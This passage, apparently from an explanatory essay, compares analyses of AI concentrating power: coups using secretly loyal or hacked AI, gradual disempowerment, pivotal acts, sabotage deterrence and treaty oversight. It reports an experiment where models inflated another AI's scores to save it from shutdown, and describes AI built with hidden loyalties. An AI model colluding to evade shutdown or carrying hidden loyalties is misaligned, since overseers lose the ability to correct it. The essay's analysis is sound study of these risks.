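They also found that police spending on control can fund better technology. Within two years of winning a first police contract after a period of unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 50 per cent, including products for commercial customers. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. That is a small step towards the future some forecasters fear,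 in which rulers no longer need many people's cooperation.

In another 2023 study, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. But this is only a correlation, and it doesn't show whether the imports helped any government survive.

### Signs that a lead could last

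A company that stayed in first place for a year or more would deserve a closer look, though OpenAI did so with GPT-4 and still lost its lead. A lead that also grew with each release would be more worrying. If Chinese models fell more than 14 months behind American ones, that would be the longest lag Epoch has recorded since 2023.

The gap could grow quickly if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research, since a better model would then help its owner build the next one sooner. If gains were compounding in this way, we would expect the frontier on the index to curve upwards. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, but that the frontier has risen in a straight line since. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because equal steps on the index don't necessarily mean equal steps in what a model can do.

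Measuring the lag in months could also hide a growing gap in ability. If both developers improve by 14 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by just under 5 points. If both speed up to 28 points a year, the same four-month lag becomes a gap of more than 9 points, twice as large as before.

Public scores would not show a lead that a company kept to itself. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model in 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, and a company might hold back a model for less public-spirited reasons. Outsiders would then see several companies taking turns in first place while one of them used something much better internally. To notice this, they would need to know when each company started using its best model, as well as when it began selling that model.

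The clearest sign that leaders can hold off their rivals would be a leader slowing its followers down. Suppose the leading companies stopped selling their best models to anyone who might distil them, and open models then fell from four months behind to twelve. That would suggest that the followers had depended on access to the leaders' models, and that the leaders could take it away. If open models stayed four months behind, the followers could evidently keep up without that access.

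## How does the claim compare with analyses of concentrated power?

A company that could hold back trailing competitors by refusing them access to its models would have some of the power that the suppression claim describes. But most people who worry about AI concentrating power are concerned with an earlier stage, when somebody takes over a country or the public loses control over the people who run it. Their analyses and the suppression claim both end with very few people or machines in charge, so it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

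### Seizing a state without soldiers

Anyone planning a coup has to persuade some soldiers to take part and the rest to stay out, and soldiers in established democracies rarely agree. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways in which AI that surpasses the best human experts could remove this obstacle.

A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. This could happen without anyone plotting it. For example, an army that fears a foreign rival might rush to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which comes first if they conflict. In some situations, the robots would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

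AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to build this loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to its successors, and eventually an army would buy weapons that ran on them. The army would test the weapons, but if the supplier was far ahead of everyone else, perhaps nobody outside the company could detect the loyalty. Researchers can already train models to deceive users about their intentions, though so far the deception is basic and easy to discover.

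Or a few people could have sole use of the best AI for hacking, planning or designing weapons. They might take control of an army's robots or secretly build their own. They wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a coup succeeds with hardly any fighting. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer gives in because he thinks the others have.

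Forethought writes much less about what happens after a coup. The new rulers could replace even their closest allies with AI, and might stay in power indefinitely. Rival AI projects matter mainly before the coup. A project with a long enough lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Suppressing rivals would then be a way to gain power as well as keep it.

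### Losing influence to nobody in particular

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of human power that requires no coup or plotters. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and pay for labour about 60 per cent, so most economic activity comes from people making things for other people.

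If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose customers to one that doesn't. Each manager who replaces workers acts sensibly, but together the managers reduce the wages that gave people a say in what the economy produces. Similarly, a state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as happens in some states that depend on oil revenue.

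People might not notice for a long time that they were losing influence, because they could be getting richer. In the less extreme version, benefits or investments give everyone a comfortable income, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford basic necessities in a booming economy.

Gradual loss of human control can last without anyone suppressing rivals, because any firm or country that puts people back in charge loses out to its competitors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI risks by their features, accordingly lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does include suppression in its worst case, where an automated state treats its own citizens as threats.

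The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, so they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He also argues that people will react to what they expect AI to do. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money, and the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise cause serious conflict before anyone has built it.

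The paper partly answers Jedlička's objection by pointing out that companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes resistance harder. The objection still matters for the comparison, because gradual disempowerment needs no suppressor only if people go along with the change. If they strike, vote for bans or riot, somebody has to defeat them or give way, and the suppression claim becomes relevant.

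### Rulers who can do without the public

In August 2026, Dean Ball opened the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, where he works, with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, a post that gives his own views. Ball (2026) argues that political power has always rested on other people's labour. Rulers needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state and workers to pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres provide the revenue, a ruler may no longer have to bargain with the public. He adds that people can lose their power while they still vote.

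In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a similar argument about elites in general. He says that rich countries built welfare states after the industrial revolution to stave off socialist revolution, and that an elite that no longer needs workers or conscripts has little reason to keep such bargains. He mentions the samurai, the best swordsmen in the world, whose position in Japanese society collapsed once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. Carvalho describes elites abandoning these bargains as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

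Carvalho also thinks a few AI companies might absorb much of the world economy. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which he compares to a national strike. OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor is a very small-scale example. Carvalho acknowledges that the threat works only if the leading companies are hard to catch up with. Open models that are a few months behind would give a country an alternative. His argument about elites doesn't depend on the leaders being hard to catch up with.

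A broader argument is that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whoever built it and even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted. Suppose an American defence research agency builds the first one and the director refuses to hand it over. If the president ordered the army to seize the data centres, the AI could defeat the army, and the director could ignore any law Congress passed. Elections might continue, but only if the director allowed them.

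People who make this argument see two possible ways to avoid this outcome. In the first, progress is slow, many people control AI at every stage, and no new generation can overpower all the copies of the previous one. Suppose the leading developer runs a million copies of its new system while everyone else runs nine million copies of the old one. If the copies' strengths add up, the new copies can't overpower the old ones as long as each new copy is weaker than nine old ones combined. But the best systems need enormous and increasingly expensive data centres, and spreading these systems widely would make misuse easier.

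The other possibility is that the AI itself protects democracy and refuses orders to end it, even from the people who built it. The AI would have to resist changes to this rule, so a mistake in the rule might be impossible to correct. It could also stop people from replacing democracy with something better.

All of this follows fairly directly if one controller has an AI that nobody can match. If two or three organisations had systems of similar strength, the director in the example would have to worry about the others, and the president might get help from one of them.

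### Staying rich because nobody can catch up

People who are rich today might also keep their position without controlling the police or an unusually powerful AI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* examines this argument, which comes from the blog No Set Gauge. In this scenario, AI does all the work, including founding and running companies, so a poor person can't get rich through talent or effort. Everyone also has an equally good AI to advise them on investments, so everyone earns the same rate of return.

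Suppose one person starts with $10 million and another with $10,000, and both fortunes grow by 50 per cent a year. After ten years the first has about $577 million and the second about $577,000. The first person still has a thousand times as much and has done nothing to hold the second back, which makes this a good example of self-sustaining persistence.

But it depends on equal returns. If the poorer investor earned 60 per cent a year and the richer one 50, the gap would close in about 107 years. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites an essay by Millidge, who argues that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Moore found the same class still running parliamentary government in 1914, so an elite can evidently lose its economic lead long before it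 leaves office.

Fortunes also depend on the law, which voters can change. If the economy grew by 50 per cent a year and a wealth tax limited the growth of old fortunes to 40 per cent, their share of total wealth would halve in about ten years. According to the post, governments are pretty likely to do something like this, because voters who no longer needed rich people to run the economy might resent supporting an idle upper class forever. The rich would then have to pay the tax or find a way to stop voters from imposing it. They might therefore keep their position against market competitors without doing anything, but still have to act to keep it against voters.

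Even without a tax, people alive at the start, including many who had owned almost nothing, could become a new upper class, vastly richer than anyone born afterwards. If returns reached a thousandfold a year for a while, somebody who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later.

### Who gains from the prediction?

The analyses so far take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that talking about it is already a way of exercising power. He says that companies that warn about superintelligence while racing to build it present themselves as indispensable guardians. The warnings help justify huge investments, and the fear that a less careful rival will get there first becomes a reason not to slow down. Meanwhile, governments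 pay less attention to people whom existing AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm.

Belief in the suppression claim could contribute to this process by attracting investors, but the claim could still be true. O'Sullivan also complains that governments aim some of their strictest rules at the largest models. Those rules apply to the leading companies, so the talk that led to them hasn't purely helped those companies, although a large company may find such rules easier to comply with than a small one would.

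O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but failed after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire them. This is good evidence that money and staff counted for more than the board's formal authority, but much weaker evidence that talk of superintelligence keeps companies in power. O'Sullivan himself says companies drop such talk when it conflicts with the interests of capital.

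Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a narrower complaint. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) agrees that the dangers are real, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he argues that, in the name of safety, a handful of private companies are coming to decide who can work on the most advanced AI. He wants a shared research effort with enough resources to compete with them. His complaint is easier to check than O'Sullivan's because it concerns who has access and doesn't require guessing anyone's motives.

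### Gaining power and keeping it

Most of these analyses explain how someone gains power or how the checks on power disappear. The suppression claim is about how a power that is already dominant stays dominant. The table shows the differences.

| Analysis | Who holds power | How they gain it | How they keep it | Must they suppress rivals? | What could stop it | What evidence would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
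| Suppression claim | A superintelligence or its controllers | The claim doesn't specify | By stopping anyone able to displace them | Yes | Rivals that stay strong enough to resist, or deals that both sides can enforce | AIs or rulers that act against a rival because it is growing stronger |
| AI-enabled coups | A head of state, a general or the head of an AI project | Through loyal AI, hidden loyalties or sole access to the best systems | By replacing everyone they used to depend on | Often on the way to power, and possibly afterwards | AI that obeys the law, audits, several suppliers, divided command | Military AI that obeys one person, or hidden loyalties that auditors miss |
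| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Competition rewards replacing people | Institutions no longer depend on people | Only if people resist | International limits on AI's role and stronger democratic control | A shrinking share of income from work, and fewer important decisions by people |
| Rule without the public's help | Whoever runs an automated state | They may already be in office | Machines supply force, administration and revenue | Only if somebody challenges them | Several centres of power that check each other | Automated states that become less responsive to their citizens |
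| Democracy ends by default | Whoever controls the first superintelligence | By building it or taking it from its builders | Nobody can defeat them | Only if somebody challenges them | Slow progress with widely shared control, or AI that protects democracy | New systems that could defeat all the older ones together |
| Persistence through capital | People who are already rich | They own capital before labour loses its value | Everyone earns the same return | Only if voters turn against them | Wealth taxes, or limits on AI investors' profits | Old fortunes that keep their share while hardly anyone gets rich by working |
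| Talk that serves incumbents | Today's AI companies | They already have it | By seeming indispensable and discouraging limits | They mainly crowd out other approaches | Public control of computing power and of decisions about AI | Warnings that bring companies money or protection from competitors |

Evidence that power is easy to gain may even count against the idea that it lasts. Forethought notes that there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Countries such as Ghana and Nigeria had several each, so many of the people who took power by force lost it the same way. If AI made coups easier for everyone, rulers might be replaced more often than they are now. A coup would lead to lasting rule only if the winner could prevent the next one.

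### One automated government

Suppose a country has replaced nine in ten of its police officers and most of its civil servants with AI systems, all from one company. Taxes on data centres provide most of the government's revenue. The country still holds elections, and the president looks likely to lose the next one.

Someone who worries about AI-enabled coups would ask whose orders the police systems follow if the president and the electoral commission disagree. If they follow the president's, he can stop the count, and too few human officers remain to refuse. If they are secretly loyal to their supplier, the supplier could stop it. Before the country automated its police, Forethought would want the systems to obey the law, several officials to share command over them, independent auditors to check them for hidden loyalties, and the government to buy from more than one company.

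A determined president could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought still thinks they would help, partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Also, some leaders might seize power only if an easy chance came up, so making it a little harder could prevent many attempts.

*Gradual Disempowerment* would predict trouble even if the president lost and left peacefully. The next government would also depend on taxes from data centres and advice from AI, so it too would have little reason to spend money on schools or listen to protesters. The paper recommends measuring how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking how complicated laws become and what share of decisions AI makes. It also recommends taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. But it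 describes limits on AI as mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone might fall behind, and says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Elections alone wouldn't reassure Ball either. He would want to know whether any company, court or other institution could still stand up to the government. He also wants any serious action an AI system takes against somebody to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, so there would have to be an official who could answer for an arrest by the automated police. But he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands of others would also be out of balance. His post introduces a research programme, and he leaves the question of how to create the right balance to later work.

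The argument that superintelligence ends democracy by default has little bearing on ordinary police software, because the argument applies only if somebody in this country controls an AI that could defeat the army. That person might be the director of a research programme, who could then ignore the president, the winner of the election and the courts.

According to the argument about capital, the supplier's shareholders would stay rich whoever won, as long as the police protected their property. A new government could try to tax them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that governments check now whether AI companies' written instructions require their systems to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. In this country, those instructions could determine whether the tax office's AI collected the tax.

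O'Sullivan would have objected before the government bought anything. He would ask who had persuaded the government that automation was inevitable and who made money from the contract. He proposes giving citizens' assemblies real authority over such purchases. He argues that people don't have to understand how predictive policing software works to decide whether the police should use it.

The suppression claim predicts that if the president keeps power, he will use the police systems against anyone who might remove him, and will do so more as those systems get stronger. He might investigate the opposition's donors, take over the supplier and forbid other companies to build comparable AI. The claim includes no remedy, but it implies that people should protect independent centres of power before anyone dominates, because a dominant ruler would target those first.

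### Where the suppression claim adds something

The claim is most useful for thinking about the period after a coup. A president who took power with the help of AI that was secretly loyal to him would know that an engineer could use the same method against him, so he would have reason to control every organisation able to build or alter such systems, including those that had supported him. The theory of AI-enabled coups explains how he took power, and the suppression claim explains why he might then close laboratories that had never opposed him.

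The suppression claim adds much less to the argument that democracy ends by default. Both include the premise that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition. The suppression claim adds only a motive, which explains why a director who tolerated elections might still forbid a second superintelligence.

Under gradual disempowerment, ordinary people could lose nearly all their influence without anyone having tried to take it from them. The suppression claim could mislead people who relied on it, because they would watch for arrests and sabotage, and there might be none as long as the public went along with the change.

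Capital and suppression are competing explanations for why the rich stay rich. Capital would be enough to explain why old fortunes lasted if voters could easily have taxed them away and chose not to. But if the owners kept their money only by weakening the vote, they would be suppressing voters who could challenge them.

It matters which explanation is right, because some of the remedies conflict. Carvalho sees competition policy as a critical tool, and Konwinski wants a well-funded alternative to the leading companies. More independent developers would make it harder for one of them to dominate. But if competition pushes people out of work and decision-making, more of it could speed up gradual disempowerment. A single government project could avoid that competition, but it would put the most powerful AI under very few people's control. Forethought advises against centralising development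 unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Redistribution has a similar drawback. A wealth tax that paid for a basic income would keep old fortunes from dominating forever. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that it would also make citizens depend on the government for money, instead of the government depending on them. In the automated country, a government that paid everyone's income could threaten to stop paying people who joined a protest, unless an independent court could force it to keep paying.

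## Should anyone want a power that suppresses rival AI?

People who worry about AI concentrating power usually see suppressing rivals as one of the dangers. Others want someone to suppress rival AI projects because they expect that one of those projects would otherwise cause a catastrophe.

In his 2005 paper on singletons, Bostrom argued that such a power could end arms races. If two countries raced to build AI because neither trusted the other to slow down, a singleton could make both slow down.

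In 2019 Bostrom added an argument he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to stop crimes before they happen, no world authority can make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could. According to *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

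One of his examples is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. If a million people knew how to do it, and one in 100,000 of them would use the bomb in any given year, there would be ten explosions a year. Police who prevented 99 per cent of them would still miss one every ten years.

Other technologies would be dangerous mainly in the hands of states. Better policing of individuals wouldn't help if, for example, a new weapon gave states a reason to launch surprise attacks. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance.

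Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that one AI or one ruler should do the policing. Several governments could share the work, and they would only have to suppress the dangerous technology, not everyone who might compete with them. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the argument, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making mass destruction easier and warned against relying too much on governance. In the roughly eighty years since the first nuclear weapon, only states have built them. A superintelligence might change that if it could design weapons that need no rare materials.

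### Using the first safe AI to stop the rest

Yudkowsky expects an unsafe superintelligence to kill everyone. Building a safe one first wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because a careless developer might build an unsafe one a few months later. He has therefore argued, in *AGI Ruin* and elsewhere, that the first team with an AI it can trust should use it for a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His best-known example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He offered this as an illustration of how drastic the act would have to be, not as a plan.

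The idea appeals to people who think alignment, or giving an AI the goals its makers intend, is very hard. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. Without the textbook, it might be easier to build an AI that does one limited job safely than one people could trust with everything.

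But the job may not be so limited. *We should think about the pivotal act again* asks what would stop people from making new chips after somebody destroyed the old ones, and suggests that the plan implies suppressing humanity forever. In a discussion of *Pivotal Act Intentions*, which argues against forcibly shutting down all other AI projects, one commenter concluded that the team would have to become the government or win existing governments over to keep society from collapsing. An AI that could do all this safely might be hardly any easier to build than a fully aligned one, in which case the plan would lose its main attraction.

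Defenders of the idea have imagined tiny machines that melt every large cluster of chips and stop anyone from building new clusters until somebody turns the machines off. Most people would lose very little, and some commenters think that loss is easily worth accepting to avoid extinction. But whoever decides when to turn the machines off would have a veto over the whole world's computing until then.

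*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first AGI probably couldn't suppress its rivals that neatly. If AI progresses fairly slowly, the AGI would have to hack into existing projects and then monitor everyone closely to prevent new ones. A weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. Other governments might also learn of the plan in advance, which would give them the same reason to strike first as the declining power in Powell's model.

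### What three doctrines imply for rivals

Whether anyone should consider a step as drastic as suppressing rival AI depends on what AI will be able to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* groups expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines.

According to the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will be able to control it and, because its lead will keep growing, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government that believes this will see every rival project as a threat to its survival, and may want to shut them all down if it wins the race. Some who hold the doctrine hope that an alliance of democracies could get so far ahead that China would expect to lose, and would therefore accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

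Supporters of the extinction doctrine mostly agree about the speed of progress but expect developers to lose control of superintelligence. That would make every project dangerous, whoever owns it, so the consistent response is to stop them all, including one's own. In 2023 many researchers and business leaders signed a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI experiments, but the halt didn't happen. The idea of a pivotal act also comes from this way of thinking, but it makes an exception for one trusted AI.

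According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much of people's work but leave separate countries and a recognisable economy in place. If so, a rival project is an ordinary competitor. A government might subsidise its own companies or restrict exports, but it would have no good reason to destroy anyone's data centres.

Many experts fit into more than one group. The paper cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under all three. He has written that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and described a future in which AI speeds up science without overturning the existing order.

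Governments could disagree in the same way, and that disagreement is itself dangerous. A government that regards AI as a normal technology might push ahead without realising that another sees this as a bid for world domination. The paper therefore urges countries to coordinate without waiting for experts to agree on which doctrine is right, because by then relations may be too bad, or progress too fast, for them to do so.

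### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a world in which states suppress each other's bids for dominance. If China saw an American project getting close to superintelligence, it would fear that the United States might use it to dominate China, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. Either fear would give China a reason to wreck the project before it was finished, and the United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese project.

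They could do so in increasingly violent ways:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the training, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens other targets, and the conflict widens.

If both governments expect this, neither should think dominance is worth pursuing. The strategy calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers during the Cold War.

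MAIM relies on data centres staying vulnerable. A very large one would take three to five times as long to build underground, and a rival could still recruit an insider or sabotage its construction. To avoid accidental wars, states would explain in advance which actions they would respond to and how, and put large data centres far from cities. They would also let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. AI inspectors might one day do this without leaking secrets, by reporting only whether a site complied.

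If MAIM works, no state dominates the others. But the superpowers would work together to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would track every advanced chip and perhaps make chips that stop working in countries where they aren't allowed. They could use the same tools to hold back smaller countries.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, objects that nobody would know when to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no obvious line that a rival must not cross. Intelligence agencies would have to judge from incomplete evidence. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival is about to break through, and that the agencies judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, whether it is or not. Over 1,000 such years they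 would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A government that acted on every alarm would start many needless conflicts, but ignoring the alarms would deter nobody.

Mazarr also doubts that the United States or China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before an attack might be able to stop it, so the threat of attack could encourage countries to hurry. And he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. During the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate.

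Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their data centres and societies hard to damage. This depends on his view that progress will be gradual. In Powell's model, too, a leader could accept a slow decline but would fight to prevent a sudden one. A sudden jump in AI would make Mazarr's promises much harder to keep. It would also leave less time to check an alarm, so his main objection to MAIM would still apply.

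### A ruler with nothing to fear

MAIM is based on the assumption that a world under one power would be terrible. In 2026 two writers debated that assumption online, supposing that superintelligence would obey the person or few people who controlled it. They exchanged private drafts for about ten rounds, each revising to answer the other's arguments, but still disagreed.

The pessimist argued that rulers treat people worse when those people have less power over them. King Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians well while his rule brought horror to the Congo. A ruler with superintelligence wouldn't need anybody's labour but might still mistreat people, as the early United States mistreated Native Americans without needing their labour. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose a religion or ideology on everyone. He would also probably choose an AI that agreed with him, and so lose touch with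 reality.

The optimist replied that nobody has ever had fully secure power. Kings could lose their lives if they lost their thrones, their advisers flattered them, and generosity used up wealth they wanted for themselves. Much of the suffering under dictators came from ignorance. One Soviet party chief promised to triple his region's meat production, and his officials slaughtered so many animals that they crippled production for years. A ruler with no rivals and an honest superintelligence would have nothing to fear, would know what was happening, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing.

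The optimist also believes that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that decades of safety and good advice would make them better. On this view, one person's control of superintelligence has a 90 to 99 per cent chance of turning out well, and perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of turning out horribly.

Leopold's case gives some support to both of them. He behaved better in Belgium, where a constitution limited his power, than in the Congo, where nothing did. But he wanted the profits from Congolese rubber, and American settlers wanted land. These cases show how badly people can use unchecked power to take what they want, but they are weaker evidence of how a ruler who already has everything would act.

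Goodwill also gives little protection when the ruler is sincerely wrong. Somebody who believes that a certain religion leads people to hell might ban it out of kindness, and having unlimited resources wouldn't change that. Honest advice could help, but only if the ruler wanted it. The optimist expects that a competent superintelligence would flatter the ruler only on request, and that the ruler would remember having asked. But plenty of powerful people have chosen to surround themselves with admirers. A reader of the debate compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and faces difficulties only when he requests them, and there is no particular reason to expect such a child to grow up wise.

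A bigger problem with the optimist's argument is timing. A ruler can feel secure only after he has dealt with his rivals and ensured that nobody can build another superintelligence. Until then, he has all the fears that the optimist blames for the cruelty of past rulers, and much better tools than they had. The optimist accepts that the transition could be rough and that competition for power favours bad people. So the argument gives some hope about a ruler who is already secure, but little reason to help anyone become one.

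The two writers also disagreed about the alternative, which is to share control of superintelligence widely. The optimist doubted that this could last. An AI that can invent weapons or build a better AI might let whoever moved first defeat everyone else, so defenders would need an answer to every new kind of attack. They could instead watch everybody closely, but that would give the power back to whoever did the watching. The pessimist answered that defences improve too, since one person's AI could find a cure for a virus that another person's AI had designed. He added that famines killed millions in India under British rule and stopped once Indians governed themselves.

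Since independence, India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943. Independence gave Indians a government they could vote out but didn't give each of them the means to make a new kind of weapon, so the example better supports making whoever controls AI answer to the public than giving everyone a superintelligence. Both writers would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that it followed human values instead of one person's orders.

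### Many AIs that check each other

In *Plural AI*, the novelist and technology investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues for many competing AIs. Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentrated power a greater danger than misuse. He thinks AI is much more like the printing press than like nuclear weapons. He points out that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Martin Luther later used the presses to break the Church's monopoly.

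Naam also argues that broad access helps defenders. A hospital with a good AI can find the flaws in its own software before criminals do. He expects break-ins to get worse at first, because attackers adapt quickly, but he thinks defence has the advantage in the long run. He also thinks competition among several companies that keep their models' weights private already makes a monopoly much less likely, and that open-weight models make it less likely still. He would like AI developers to use their systems to check each other's.

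Those checks might be weaker than they sound. In experiments by Song's team, models assessing another AI sometimes inflated its scores to save it from shutdown. The comparison with printing is also limited, because a press can't use the books it prints. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Yudkowsky does believe that, so much of their disagreement is about what AI could do rather than how much freedom people should have.

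Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, by Wolf Tivy, argues instead that no singleton could hold together. Tivy observes that minds and states unite mainly to overcome outside resistance. A power that ruled the world would meet none, so its armies, agencies and industries would start competing for control. Its values would also become outdated as it changed the world. He notes that MIRI researchers spent years looking for mathematical designs that would keep an AI's goals and unity intact, but ran into theorems that limit what a system can prove about itself.

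Tivy's examples of disunity come from humans and their institutions, and an AI made of copies that check each other might stay more united. The theorems don't show that a system will break down, since a system can behave reliably without being able to prove that it will. But if Tivy is right, a power that suppressed every rival would be a poor safeguard, because its own factions might fight each other with superintelligent weapons. He expects AGI, if it works, to cause human extinction, and he doesn't claim that a world of many AIs would be safe.

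The usual objection to having many powerful AIs is that each one adds another chance of catastrophe. If 100 organisations each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attempting something catastrophic, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them tries. A single ruler with the same 1 per cent chance, whom nobody could stop, would pose a 1 per cent risk. Having many organisations would therefore carry a lower risk of catastrophe only if the others stopped more than about 99 per cent of attempts. This comparison leaves out oppression, though, and a ruler who never caused a catastrophe could still make people miserable for centuries.

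### Stopping projects without ruling the world

These arguments support stopping some AI projects much more strongly than giving one ruler the power to stop any project. A ruler would use that power to stop competitors, whereas a treaty body could stop dangerous projects under rules its members had agreed on.

A country on the body's governing council might secretly train a kind of AI that the treaty bans, while a small foreign company releases a safe, legal model that takes customers from council members' companies. A treaty body that did its job would stop the council member and leave the small company alone, but a ruler would be tempted to do the opposite.

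A treaty isn't enough to prevent this. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. It has probably helped to limit their spread, but it also protects those five countries' advantage. A treaty that let today's leading AI developers keep improving their best systems while everyone else had to stop would legally suppress their rivals. To avoid this, the limits would have to apply to every member and depend on how dangerous a system is, such as whether it can design weapons or improve itself without human control.

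*Superintelligence Strategy* is right that a moratorium without verification would be ineffective, since each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Inspectors would need to count chips and visit data centres, and the body enforcing the moratorium would need some way to halt a banned project. It must not build a superintelligence to do this. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that an institution might have to stay ahead of everyone else's AI to monitor it, but a treaty body that did so would have the monopoly people should fear. It could instead monitor chips and electricity use, which doesn't require an AI as capable as the one it is trying to prevent. That works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware, because if a few home computers were enough, inspectors would have to search people's homes.

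The jobs of inspecting sites, judging violations and enforcing decisions should also go to different organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no army and reports serious violations to the UN Security Council. A country or company that thought inspectors had treated it unfairly should be able to appeal to a court that the council doesn't control. And if inspectors reported only whether a site complied, council members couldn't use them to steal the site's designs.

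*Superintelligence Strategy* mentions a joint off-switch for AI projects. If using the switch took the votes of five out of seven states, no country alone could turn it against a competitor, and anyone seeking control of it would need to win over five governments. But any three states could block its use to protect an ally that was breaking the rules. Requiring only four votes would make the switch quicker to use but easier to capture.

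An expiry date would help stop emergency powers from becoming permanent, because members would have to vote to renew them. A right to leave would protect members from a body that abused its power, but it could defeat the treaty's purpose. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An AI treaty could reduce this danger by requiring a country to shut down its largest data centres before it leaves and to let inspectors from several other members confirm the shutdown.
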